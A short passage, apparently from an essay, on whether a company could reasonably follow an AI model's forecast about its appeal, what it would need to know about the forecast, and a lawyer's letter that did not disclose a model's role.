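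A lawyer's client is in a different position, because the decision is her own. The company that lost its contract dispute could reasonably follow a model's forecast about its appeal, even against its lawyer's instinct, if the model had a better record on similar appeals. The company would need to know that the forecast came from a model, how often such forecasts had been right, and which facts the model hadn't been given. The American Bar Association's opinion says that lawyers may not rely on a model alone to advise clients, and it is unclear whether a client's consent would change that. The company was never asked for consent, because the letter didn't mention a model.
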